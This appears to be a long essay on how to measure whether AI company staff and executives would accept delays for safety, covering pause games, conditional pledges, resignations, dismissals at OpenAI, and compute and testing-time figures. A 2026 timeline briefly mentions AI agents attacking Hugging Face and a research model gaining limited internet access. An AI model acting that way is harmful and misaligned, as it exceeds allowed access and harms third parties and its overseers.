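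Both executives would refuse to pause alone, and both would prefer a joint pause because 10 is better than 3. A survey therefore also has to ask what each would do if the competitor had already paused.

When the first executive doesn't know what the competitor will do, the decision depends on trust. If q is the probability that the competitor pauses, the expected score is 10q for pausing and 7q + 3(1 − q) for continuing, so pausing is better when q is above 50%. An executive who refuses to pause may therefore want to race, or may think there is only a 40% chance that the competitor will pause.

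*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a theoretical model of two countries developing superintelligence. Each country pauses if it thinks losing control of AI would be bad enough, and its threshold depends on whether its rival pauses or races. The table above corresponds to the paper's "Trust" world. In another world, the leader pauses while the country behind races to catch up. A survey of AI staff should therefore specify whether the respondent's imaginary company is ahead or behind.

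*Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) found such divided preferences among parents of teenagers. In the first experiment, 993 American parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. If a parent's figure was higher than a randomly drawn sum, the parent got the subscription, and otherwise got that sum in cash. Under these rules, exaggerating can leave a parent worse off. A parent who values the subscription at $20 but says $35 could get it instead of $30 in cash.

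Parents gave a figure for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average was about $11 higher at 80% than at 20%, an increase of more than 60%. Yet 44% of parents said they would prefer a world where no students were allowed to use AI. Among parents who had also read that unrestricted AI use could harm students' quantitative reasoning, 57% preferred that world, but they were willing to pay about as much as the other parents.

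If AI staff are like these parents, bad news about AI risk could increase support for a joint slowdown without making anybody more willing to slow down alone. But the parents had real money at stake only when they valued the subscription, not when they wished for a world without AI in schools. Some of the conflict between their two answers may therefore be the ordinary gap between what people say and what they do.

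An AI company could adapt the method for its engineers. It could ask them how much pay they would give up to spend next month on safety testing instead of their usual project if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their team did the same. It would then carry out the exchange using each engineer's answer for the percentage closest to the share of the team that actually switched. Engineers might adjust their answers because their employer would see them, but a false answer could cost them money.

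### Asking for a threshold

Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", as Axios reported. The remark expresses conditional willingness but doesn't specify how many others would have to join. Researchers can measure this threshold by having survey respondents complete the sentence "I would pause my work if at least __% of my peers did". An answer of 0% means the person would pause alone, and the form should also offer "never".

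Suppose 100 researchers give these answers:

| Would pause if at least this share had paused | Researchers |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 20 |
| 30% | 40 |
| Never | 30 |

In a group of 100 researchers, the first ten pause, which is enough for the next 20 to join them, and those 30 are enough for the next 40, so 70 people stop work. But if just one of the first ten decides never to pause, nobody follows the other nine. An observer would then see 9% of researchers pausing instead of 70%, although the other 99 have exactly the same preferences as before. So if we see few people act, we can't conclude that few are willing.

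The question has to specify who the peers are, because half of one's own team is very different from half of the staff at every frontier company. It should also specify how long the pause would last. Even then, someone who doesn't want to pause at all can safely answer "90%".

Conditions can also make a commitment harder to accept. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a conditional pause isn't always easier for a company to agree to than a unilateral one. A company that promises to pause if others do has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether they have, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. He favours a pause that one company starts alone, on its own terms, and ends if nobody follows. Surveys of executives should include this option too, since a person might reject both an indefinite pause and a pact with competitors but accept a two-month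 delay as an experiment.

### A pledge to walk out together

In a conditional pledge, people promise to act if enough others make the same promise. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, suggests one for researchers at frontier companies. Each would agree to stop working on more capable models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier company signed the same pledge. The proposal does not specify K or N. Its provisional list of companies is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

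In the example with 100 researchers, a pledge that took effect at 50 signatures would still work without the person who lost their nerve. The other 69 willing researchers could sign and would all stop together, instead of only nine stopping.

Researchers would sign with their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect. Until then, a website would show only the number of signatures from each company, with labels such as "Org. A" in place of the companies' names. Secrecy matters to many of these people. By 28 July 2026, 267 of the 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had chosen to be anonymous, even though signing that letter didn't commit anyone to stop work.

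The proposal's first step is a survey asking staff whether they would publicly sign any version of the pledge and what would stop them. This would be close to the missing survey of how much delay frontier-company staff would accept, especially if it asked about several values of N and K. A researcher who would sign for one month but not six has given a rough upper limit on D(r), at least for a joint pause.

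The biggest practical obstacle is confirming, without alerting employers, that respondents work at a frontier company. The proposal's author knows of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. The survey would probably also need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a university or similar partner. Employees who walked out could lose their income or their jobs. If they lost their jobs, staff on H-1B visas, a common US work permit, would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might also draw their government's attention.

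The author couldn't lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted it. Nobody seems to have publicly launched the pledge or the survey since.

Even a successful pledge would need careful interpretation, because its trigger depends on the least willing company. If N were 50, the pledge would not take effect with 300 signatures at each of six companies and only 49 at the seventh. A researcher confident that one company would never reach 50 could sign without expecting to lose anything. If the pledge had a 2% chance of taking effect, and walking out would cost $100,000 in pay, the expected cost of signing would be only $2,000. Signatures would be much more informative once every company was close to the trigger.

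"Walking away" also covers very different sacrifices. Under the proposal, it could mean taking a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work but doing only safety projects. A survey would have to ask about each separately, because an engineer willing to take a three-month sabbatical may not be willing to risk being fired.

### Small stakes and real careers

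In the race game, 56% of choices were Unsafe, but that is not a sound estimate for AI staff. The prize was £2, while an engineer at a frontier company may own shares worth more than a house. The experimenters set the prize, the chance of a setback and the extra half-step that Unsafe players gained, and the 56% depends on all three.

The direction of an effect found in these games is more likely than its size to carry over to AI companies. If people copy a reckless rival when they stand to lose £2, AI staff could well do the same when they stand to lose much more, since falling behind would hurt them more too. But higher stakes also give people more reason to think before they act. Unlike a company, an online player has no lawyers, board or reputation to protect, and will never meet the rival again.

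The games leave out career incentives. The forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* points out that staff angered by a pause could leave and speed up a competitor's work, though its author admits to knowing almost nothing about how AI companies are run. An executive who would personally accept a long delay might therefore still refuse to pause for fear of losing the company's best engineers.

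Money may hold employees back in a similar way. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a 2026 forum discussion, argues that union contracts already address many of employees' worries through strike funds, immigration clauses and rules that let shares continue to vest during a strike. A choice task could include such protections as an attribute. If engineers would join a three-month pause with a strike fund but not without one, their refusal has more to do with lost pay than with their view of the risk.

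Researchers could also test how much the choice of players matters by having AI staff and members of the public play the same game for the same prizes. Some of each group could play for £2 and others for £200. If staff and public responded alike to a reckless rival, and the larger prize made little difference, experiments with public players and small prizes would deserve more trust. If the staff played much more safely than the public, researchers would still have to work out whether the staff were more careful people or had guessed what the game was testing.

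## Letters, resignations and other acts by individuals

Some AI staff have risked money, their jobs or the goodwill of colleagues over safety by signing letters, resigning in protest or criticising their employers on camera. These were real choices, so hypothetical bias isn't a problem. But people sign letters and leave jobs for many reasons, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

### When an act is evidence of a preference

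A costly signal is an act that tells us something about a person's priorities because it costs more to people who don't share them. What matters is the cost after subtracting whatever the person gains. Let c be the price of acting and s the side benefit that anybody would get from it, such as praise or attention. Let v be what acting is worth to a particular person because of their concern for safety. That person acts if

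v + s > c

If s is larger than c, even people with no concern (v = 0) will act, so the act is no evidence of concern. If c is larger, only people who care enough to make up the difference will act.

Some people who would not accept a delay for safety still sign letters or resign in protest, so an act is strong evidence only if it is much more common among people who would accept one. Suppose half of a company's staff would accept a delay. If 40% of that half and 30% of the other half sign a letter, 57% of the signers would accept a delay, only slightly more than the 50% among all staff. If 2% of the half who would accept a delay resign in protest, and 0.1% of the other half do, 95% of those who resign would accept one.

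A letter or resignation is evidence about the person who acted. To learn about the whole staff, we also need to know how many people could have acted and did not. Even then, we can't tell how many were concerned, because twelve resignations could come from 600 concerned employees who each had a 2% chance of leaving, or from 150 who each had an 8% chance.

### What a signature cost

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories on the day it was published, 28 July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). More people signed later. The signatories ask the US government to back an international effort to build technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They neither promise to slow their own work nor ask their employers to slow down.

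Many signatories may not want a slowdown yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to slow down later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went a little further in his comment on the statement, saying he would like companies to start designing pacing mechanisms before the government gets involved.

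Signing the letter also required little sacrifice. Amodei signed, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, as Stan noted. Engineers at either company who signed were agreeing with their employer, and on some teams not signing may have been more awkward. For those employees, s could easily have been larger than c.

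About 24% of the signatories on publication day signed anonymously. Some presumably expected trouble if their names appeared, while others may just dislike publicity. Anonymity made signing safer but also removed the praise, so people who didn't care about the subject had little reason to sign. An anonymous signature may therefore be better evidence of sincerity than a named one, though only about wanting the tools requested.

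The share of OpenAI staff who signed is unknown because there seems to be no reliable public count of eligible employees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. That would be about 20% of 2,000 eligible employees but only 5% of 8,000. It is also unclear whether the count should include staff such as recruiters and accountants. A low share wouldn't show that the rest opposed pacing, since some may never have seen the letter and others may have thought it too weak to sign.

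The best-known earlier letter, an open letter from March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The 2026 signatories named no delay, but they work at the kind of company that would have had to pause, while most of the prominent 2023 signatories didn't. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and announced a new AI company less than four months later.

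### Giving up shares

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 had a much clearer cost. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before they get to keep their shares. Coxon left after four, so he got none. The value of those shares isn't public, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

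The timing of Coxon's departure is the best evidence that he was sincere. If he had wanted to leave anyway, he could have waited two months, collected the shares and published the same post. He pointed out to Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which is a good reply to people who suspect that warnings about AI are marketing.

He may have had other motives. Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, an audience that could launch a career in campaigning. He could hardly have counted on reaching so many people, although he might have expected public interest in that summer's AI hacking incidents to fade within two months. He still owns OpenAI shares, which could benefit if Anthropic lost ground. But that motive seems unlikely, because he criticised OpenAI's staff more harshly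 than Anthropic's, saying that those at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He may also have disliked the job, and a researcher with his experience can probably find another well-paid one. None of these motives explains the lost shares as well as real alarm does.

Coxon told Axios, however, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to, not about a particular release. We also can't infer his D(r), the longest delay he would accept, from his resignation, because he gave up money rather than time and there is no release decision of his to examine.

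Few earlier resignations were as expensive. Axios notes that other AI researchers, particularly at Google, resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, was an exception. The company was then threatening departing staff with the loss of even their vested equity unless they promised never to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused, although by his account the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI soon dropped the threat, and he kept the equity. His refusal is just as strong as evidence, because he expected to lose the equity when he refused.

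The wave of departures that included Kokotajlo's is also one of the few for which we have a figure for the share of staff who left. Fortune (2024) reported in October that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left over the few months to August 2024. To interpret that figure, we would need to know what share of staff left other teams over the same period. If it was 15%, the excess among safety-focused staff would still be large, at about 35 percentage points.

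But people left for different reasons, and many gave up little. Jan Leike, who complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic, as did Schulman. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder, started his own AI company. People who move to a competitor may think it is more responsible, but they haven't shown that they want AI to advance more slowly. Fortune (2024) reported in August that Kokotajlo suspected his colleagues shared his belief that OpenAI wasn't ready for AGI, but that he could not speak for all of them.

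A single resignation letter can express several motives. When Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026, he cited conflicts over values and warned of rising global crises as well as problems with AI, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*. A researcher who counted his departure as a vote for slower AI would be inferring a good deal beyond his stated reasons.

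### Why worried people stay

Two Anthropic team leaders, Hubinger (whose estimate of extinction risk appeared earlier) and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon wrote and kept their jobs. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If Marks is right about seniority, the people with the most power to slow development are among the most worried, and most of them stay at their companies.

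People who stay at AI companies may think they can do more good inside. Coxon described this belief at Anthropic. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) summarises his account as saying that the company was racing to get there first because it thought itself the only responsible one. Lawfare made a related point about Sutskever and Leike, that OpenAI was arguably the best place for top researchers who were seriously concerned about AI risk. On that view, staying is weak evidence that a researcher is indifferent to risk, and leaving is stronger evidence of alarm than it would be in an ordinary job.

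The argument is reasonable, but convenient for anyone with unvested shares. One check would be to see what worried staff do once they can sell. If many leave within months of a public share sale, they had probably stayed for the money. If they stay, it is more plausible that they believe their work there reduces the danger.

Departures also affect later surveys. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers would accept a long delay, and 20 of those 40 resign. If the remaining 80 all answered a survey honestly, 25% would say they would accept the delay, down from 40%, although nobody had changed their mind.

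### Speaking on camera

Employees who criticise their company by name while still working there risk losing their jobs. In September 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published video testimonies from current and former AI researchers, described in a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said that "frontier labs are racing each other, kind of blindfolded". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more.

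Uribe's remark was probably the riskier of the two, because it accused a group of companies, including Uribe's employer, of recklessness. A manager would find that harder to welcome than a high estimate of extinction risk. Such an estimate was hardly scandalous by then, since Anthropic was planning to warn its own investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Former staff risk less than current employees by speaking publicly. Rosie Campbell left OpenAI in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving left both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each now helps to run a nonprofit that may benefit from the attention. Irving's comments are still useful because they are about pace. He said that the companies' version of pacing the frontier is "don't speed up a lot", and that they exaggerate how much the problem is purely one of coordination. He was calling for companies to slow down unilaterally, which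 current employees rarely do in public.

We can't tell from the videos how common such views are. Palisade campaigns on AI risk and collected the testimonies itself, so it would have had little reason to include engineers who weren't worried. The number of people who declined to appear would be more informative than the number who agreed, especially if those who declined gave their reasons.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

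Two days after Reuters covered the videos, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had brought in. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the employees' statement made popular.

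OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It later said that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. It also released an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI has not disclosed exactly what the three did.

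The three give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he heard he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang says the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's email. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported the mistake within minutes. They also deny leaking to the press.

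Outsiders can't settle which account is right. METR, which might know more about Korbak's part, declined to comment to NPR.

Earlier cases are just as hard to interpret. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers who had worked on safety, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking (Woo and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*). In early 2026, it dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed sexual content in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies (Landymore, *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*). An employee could conclude that OpenAI repeatedly uses pretexts to dismiss safety staff. But safety staff handle unusually sensitive information and talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so they may break confidentiality rules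 more often.

Estimating the danger of speaking up requires counting the people who did so and kept their jobs. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the letter, and there seems to be no report that the company punished anyone for it. Three dismissals are few by comparison. But employees don't necessarily calculate the risk this way, and a security guard walking a colleague out of the building, as Korbak says happened to him, is easier to remember than 394 signatures with no reported punishment.

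### How one case can change later answers

Wang warned the remaining staff that people who "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups" could be fired next, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Such a warning can discourage honest survey answers even from employees who doubt it. Suppose an engineer with $2 million in unvested shares thought a critical answer had a 0.1% chance of getting her fired. If the news raises her estimate to 1%, her expected loss from answering honestly rises from $2,000 to $20,000, which few people would accept for the sake of a questionnaire.

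OpenAI's account of the dismissals could make staff nearly as nervous as the researchers' account. An employee who fully believes that the company dismissed three people for mishandling information has good reason to avoid telling an outside survey team about unfinished tests on an unreleased model. The safest course is not to answer at all, so the survey's problem becomes non-response rather than dishonest answers.

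The effect on survey results could be large. Suppose 40% of staff think their company gives safety tests too little time. If one in ten of them hid this view before October 2026 and four in ten hid it afterwards, the share reporting it would fall from 36% to 24%. A company might then cite the survey as evidence that its staff had become more satisfied.

The effect of the dismissals on survey answers also depends on the question. Staff may have become more afraid to criticise their employer, but the dismissals gave them no new reason to hide that they would release a model early. If anything, "agree" may have become a slightly safer answer to the example item where employees think their company has lost patience with its safety team.

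Researchers could look for this effect by comparing OpenAI with other companies before and after the dismissals, using direct and indirect questions. If only the direct answers changed at OpenAI, fear would be a better explanation than a change of opinion. The comparison needs a survey from before October 2026. One possible source is the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which had surveyed employees of frontier companies while studying barriers to whistleblowing, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Its questions may not have been about delay, but repeating them could show whether staff have become more afraid to speak.

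Twenty House Democrats responded to the case by asking Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Their request might reassure some employees, but it might also remind others that Congress can demand records, perhaps including those of a survey.

### Using the signatures to test a survey method

The signatures have a use that has nothing to do with how sincere they are. Studies of list experiments and randomised response rarely know the true answer, and the best exceptions compared survey estimates with official voting records or election results. *Pacing the Frontier* offers something similar for AI staff, because most of the names are public. A researcher could test the crosswise model as follows:

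1. Make a list of staff to invite, and check which of them appear among the public signatories.
2. Ask a random half directly whether this statement is true of them: "My name is on the public list of signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*." Ask the other half with the crosswise model.
3. Record who finishes the survey, but keep that record separate from the answers.
4. Calculate the share of public signatories in each half, counting only people who finished, and compare it with that half's estimate.

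Counting only people who finished is essential, because signatories are probably more willing to answer a survey about AI. Wording the statement as "I signed" would also cause errors, because anonymous signatories could truthfully agree even though their names aren't on the public list.

The table assumes that the true share of signatories is 10%. It shows the average estimates the two questions would give if a tenth of non-signatories falsely claimed to have signed when asked directly, or if one person in five picked a crosswise answer at random.

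| What goes wrong | Direct question | Crosswise model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10% | 10% |
| False claims to the direct question | 19% | 10% |
| Random ticking in the crosswise model | 10% | 18% |
| Both | 19% | 18% |

In the last row, the two methods give nearly the same estimate, and both are almost double the true figure. A researcher who had only these estimates would conclude that everybody had been honest, but checking them against the public list would show that both were too high.

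The test needs a fairly large sample. If 1,000 people answer the crosswise question and 10% of them are signatories, the margin of error is about ±6 points, and the researcher has roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting the error caused by random ticking. With a list experiment of the same size, the margin is about ±12 points, and the researcher would usually miss the error. Inviting extra signatories would not necessarily help. If they made up half the sample, random ticking would leave the estimate at 50%, so the test could not detect careless answers.

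Passing the test would show that AI staff understand and follow the instructions, but not that they trust the method with a secret, because the names it checks are already on a public website. The anonymous signatories do have a secret, and the letter's organisers could tell researchers how many work at each company. But if 10% of staff signed and 24% of those did so anonymously, anonymous signatories would make up only 2.4% of staff, too few to measure with 1,000 respondents. The proposed pledge to walk out together would provide a better test if somebody launched it, since it would keep names secret but publish a count for each company.

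## What companies do when safety costs time or money

Staff can sign letters or resign, but only a company can hold back a model or move computing power into safety research. Outsiders can observe some of these decisions, which involve far more money than any survey or laboratory game. But companies report most of the evidence themselves, and every measure can improve without any gain in safety.

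| Measure | Who reports it | An easy way to look better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power for safety research | The company; outsiders estimate only broader categories | Relabel ordinary research as safety research |
| Staff working on safety | Nobody regularly; outsiders count publications instead | Publish less about other research |
| Testing time before release | The company, if anyone | Start the clock on an unfinished version |
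| Models delayed or withheld | The company, often afterwards | Announce a delay that would have happened anyway |
| Promises kept | The company, judging goals that it wrote | Set easy goals and rewrite hard ones |
| Lobbying | Companies file their spending; critics and leaks reveal their positions | Support a weak bill that would replace a stronger one |

### Computing power

A frontier AI company uses its chips to serve customers, develop stronger models and make those models safer. The share of its computing power ("compute") that goes to safety research is a sacrifice, because it is unavailable for the other two uses. That share is also fairly easy to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

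In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of the company's research compute between 13 and 20 July, and that research driven by AI systems used about 12%, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). No other frontier company seems to have published a comparable figure. The estimate covers only one week, and Anthropic chose the week and did the labelling.

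*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If 60% of that went to research, safety's 6% of the research spending would be about $360 million for the quarter.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compiles most of the available figures and then models how a company might divide its compute. The table separates those figures from the model's starting split, which is easy to mistake for a measurement.

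| Figure | Value | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety's share of Anthropic's research compute, one week in July 2026 | About 6% | Anthropic's estimate, from best-effort labels |
| Paying customers' share of Anthropic's compute spending | At most 38% in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026 | Anthropic's financial statements |
| Research and development's share of Anthropic's compute spending, 2025 | About 60% | Outside estimate |
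| Research and development's share of OpenAI's compute spending | About three-quarters in 2024 and half in 2025 | Outside estimates |
| Split between capability research, safety research and customers | 50%, 5% and 45% | Assumed for the model |
| Chance of catastrophe if a company goes at full speed | 75%, with 25% as a lower case | A judgement taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |

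The 73% in the second row includes compute for free users and Anthropic's internal use of its models, so it isn't the share the company spent on research in early 2026. Gan also cites a 2024 appeal in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, although budgets include salaries and the appeal's category is broader.

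The model converts a share of compute into a delay, which can be compared with D(r), the longest acceptable delay. Gan assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it gets. A company that cuts capability research from 50% to 25% of its compute therefore does that research at 71% of its former pace. Because its stock of chips doubles every six months, it finishes 18 months' worth of progress only 4.1 months late. Under these assumptions, a company willing to wait about three weeks could move six percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety research, raising safety's share from 5% to 11%, without reducing the compute that serves customers.

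Those conversions depend on the square-root assumption, which no one has measured directly. The model's risk estimates have even weaker support. It predicts that raising safety's share from 5% to about 15% by reducing customers' share would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, but both the 75% and the assumed productivity of safety research come from judgements about an imagined future.

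The measured shares also depend on how companies classify their work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the work as either safety or product development. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition meant to hold up when companies reframe their work to avoid it. It counts doubtful cases as capability research, on the grounds that wrongly including harmless work does less damage than missing work that speeds up AI.

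Auditors would also have to find all the chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, describes how companies could cheat by misreporting what the visible chips are doing or by running forbidden work on chips the auditors don't know about. Checking a promise that doesn't mention compute can also require finding all the chips. To confirm Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research, somebody would have to check that the model wasn't running on any of the company's machines.

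Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think that the pressure to cheat would make simple disclosure unreliable, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. An error of six percentage points would hardly matter in their illustration of a slowdown, in which capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, but it would be as large as the entire safety share that Anthropic reported. Audits could therefore confirm a big slowdown long before they could detect a rise in a company's safety research from 6% to 8%.

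Outside estimates don't yet show how much compute AI developers use for safety. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how its researchers estimate the compute that five frontier developers use for research and for running models, but the estimates don't separate safety research from other research.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team that was supposed to use it, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for compute and never delivered the 20%.

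Even as written, the promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and none of what it bought later. You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples every year. If its compute grew at that rate, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total three years later. A company that wanted to bind itself would promise a share of all the compute it uses each quarter and have an outside party measure that share.

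### Staff and testing time

No frontier company seems to publish the share of its technical staff who work on safety. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses publications as a substitute. The researchers collected the titles of the companies' papers and posts, had a language model judge which were about safety, and estimated how the safety share changed over time. They warn against comparing Google DeepMind directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because adding a paper to an index is different from putting a post on the front page of a company's website.

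Secrecy is a bigger problem for this measure. If a company publishes 40 safety papers and 60 others, the safety share is 40%. If it then keeps 40 of the others secret for commercial reasons, the share rises to 67% even though the company is doing the same research. Competition gives companies a reason to withhold papers this way, so a rising share of safety publications could be a sign of stronger competition.

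Testing time would be a closer match to the example item about releasing a model before its safety tests are finished, but no systematic figures exist for 2026. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. Days of testing are hard to compare across years, because automated tests can now finish in an afternoon work that once took weeks. A company can also test an early version for two months, then release a later version after testing it for two days.

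Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies publish both the time they took to build a system and the time they took to check it. If building time fell from twelve months to three and checking time fell from two months to one week, checking would have shrunk from a sixth of the building time to less than a tenth. The figures would be more useful if companies also reported how many weeks of planned tests were unfinished at release, which would put an upper limit on the delay they were willing to accept.

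### Promises kept and weakened

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme at breaking through its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company's public archive of its former safety goals, reports that it finished on 6 October 2026. Anthropic itself set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. Meeting the goal took effort but did not require delaying any model, so it is better evidence of competence than of willingness to accept delay.

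A promise to stop is more informative, and Anthropic weakened one. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses criticisms of the company by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation. One is that the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, abandoned a commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

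The change looks like Anthropic became less willing to stop unilaterally, but the company may have been admitting that it was already less willing than its commitment implied. An honest statement of a commitment's limits is more informative than a promise to stop that nobody expects the company to keep. After dropping the commitment, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, so its later conduct doesn't clearly show either decline or restraint.

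Companies can also fall short on safety without deciding to. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported in August that the filters had been off for 11 months in exchanges between Anthropic's models and its contractors. Anthropic could probably have closed this gap without delaying a release, and if so, pressure from competitors is a poor excuse. But we know about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in its own risk report and downgraded an earlier verdict on its safeguards, so a company that never checked for such gaps would appear to have a better record.

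### Pauses, launches and withheld models in 2026

Five decisions in 2026 come closest to the trade-off between safety and speed.

| Date | What the company did | Known cost | What prompted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations | Sales to everybody else, amount unpublished | The model's hacking ability; no known incident |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some training | Two weeks of part of its training | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
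| September | OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models | No delay | Competition for customers |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI said that it was holding back a stronger model | Sales, amount unpublished | No detailed public explanation |

Of these cases, the April decision to delay Mythos is the best evidence that a company will unilaterally delay for safety, because no accident or government order is known to have forced it. Amodei lists the delay among the safety measures that cost Anthropic money, along with its strict biological safeguards and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these measures were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to take them.

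Restricting Mythos probably cost Anthropic less than the sales the model would have made. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1* (2026), which Gan quotes, that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. Chips that weren't running Mythos for the public could run other models for paying customers, so Anthropic gave up the difference between what the two would have earned. Anthropic also had a selfish reason for caution, since a serious cyberattack carried out with Mythos would have been a disaster for the company as well as the victims.

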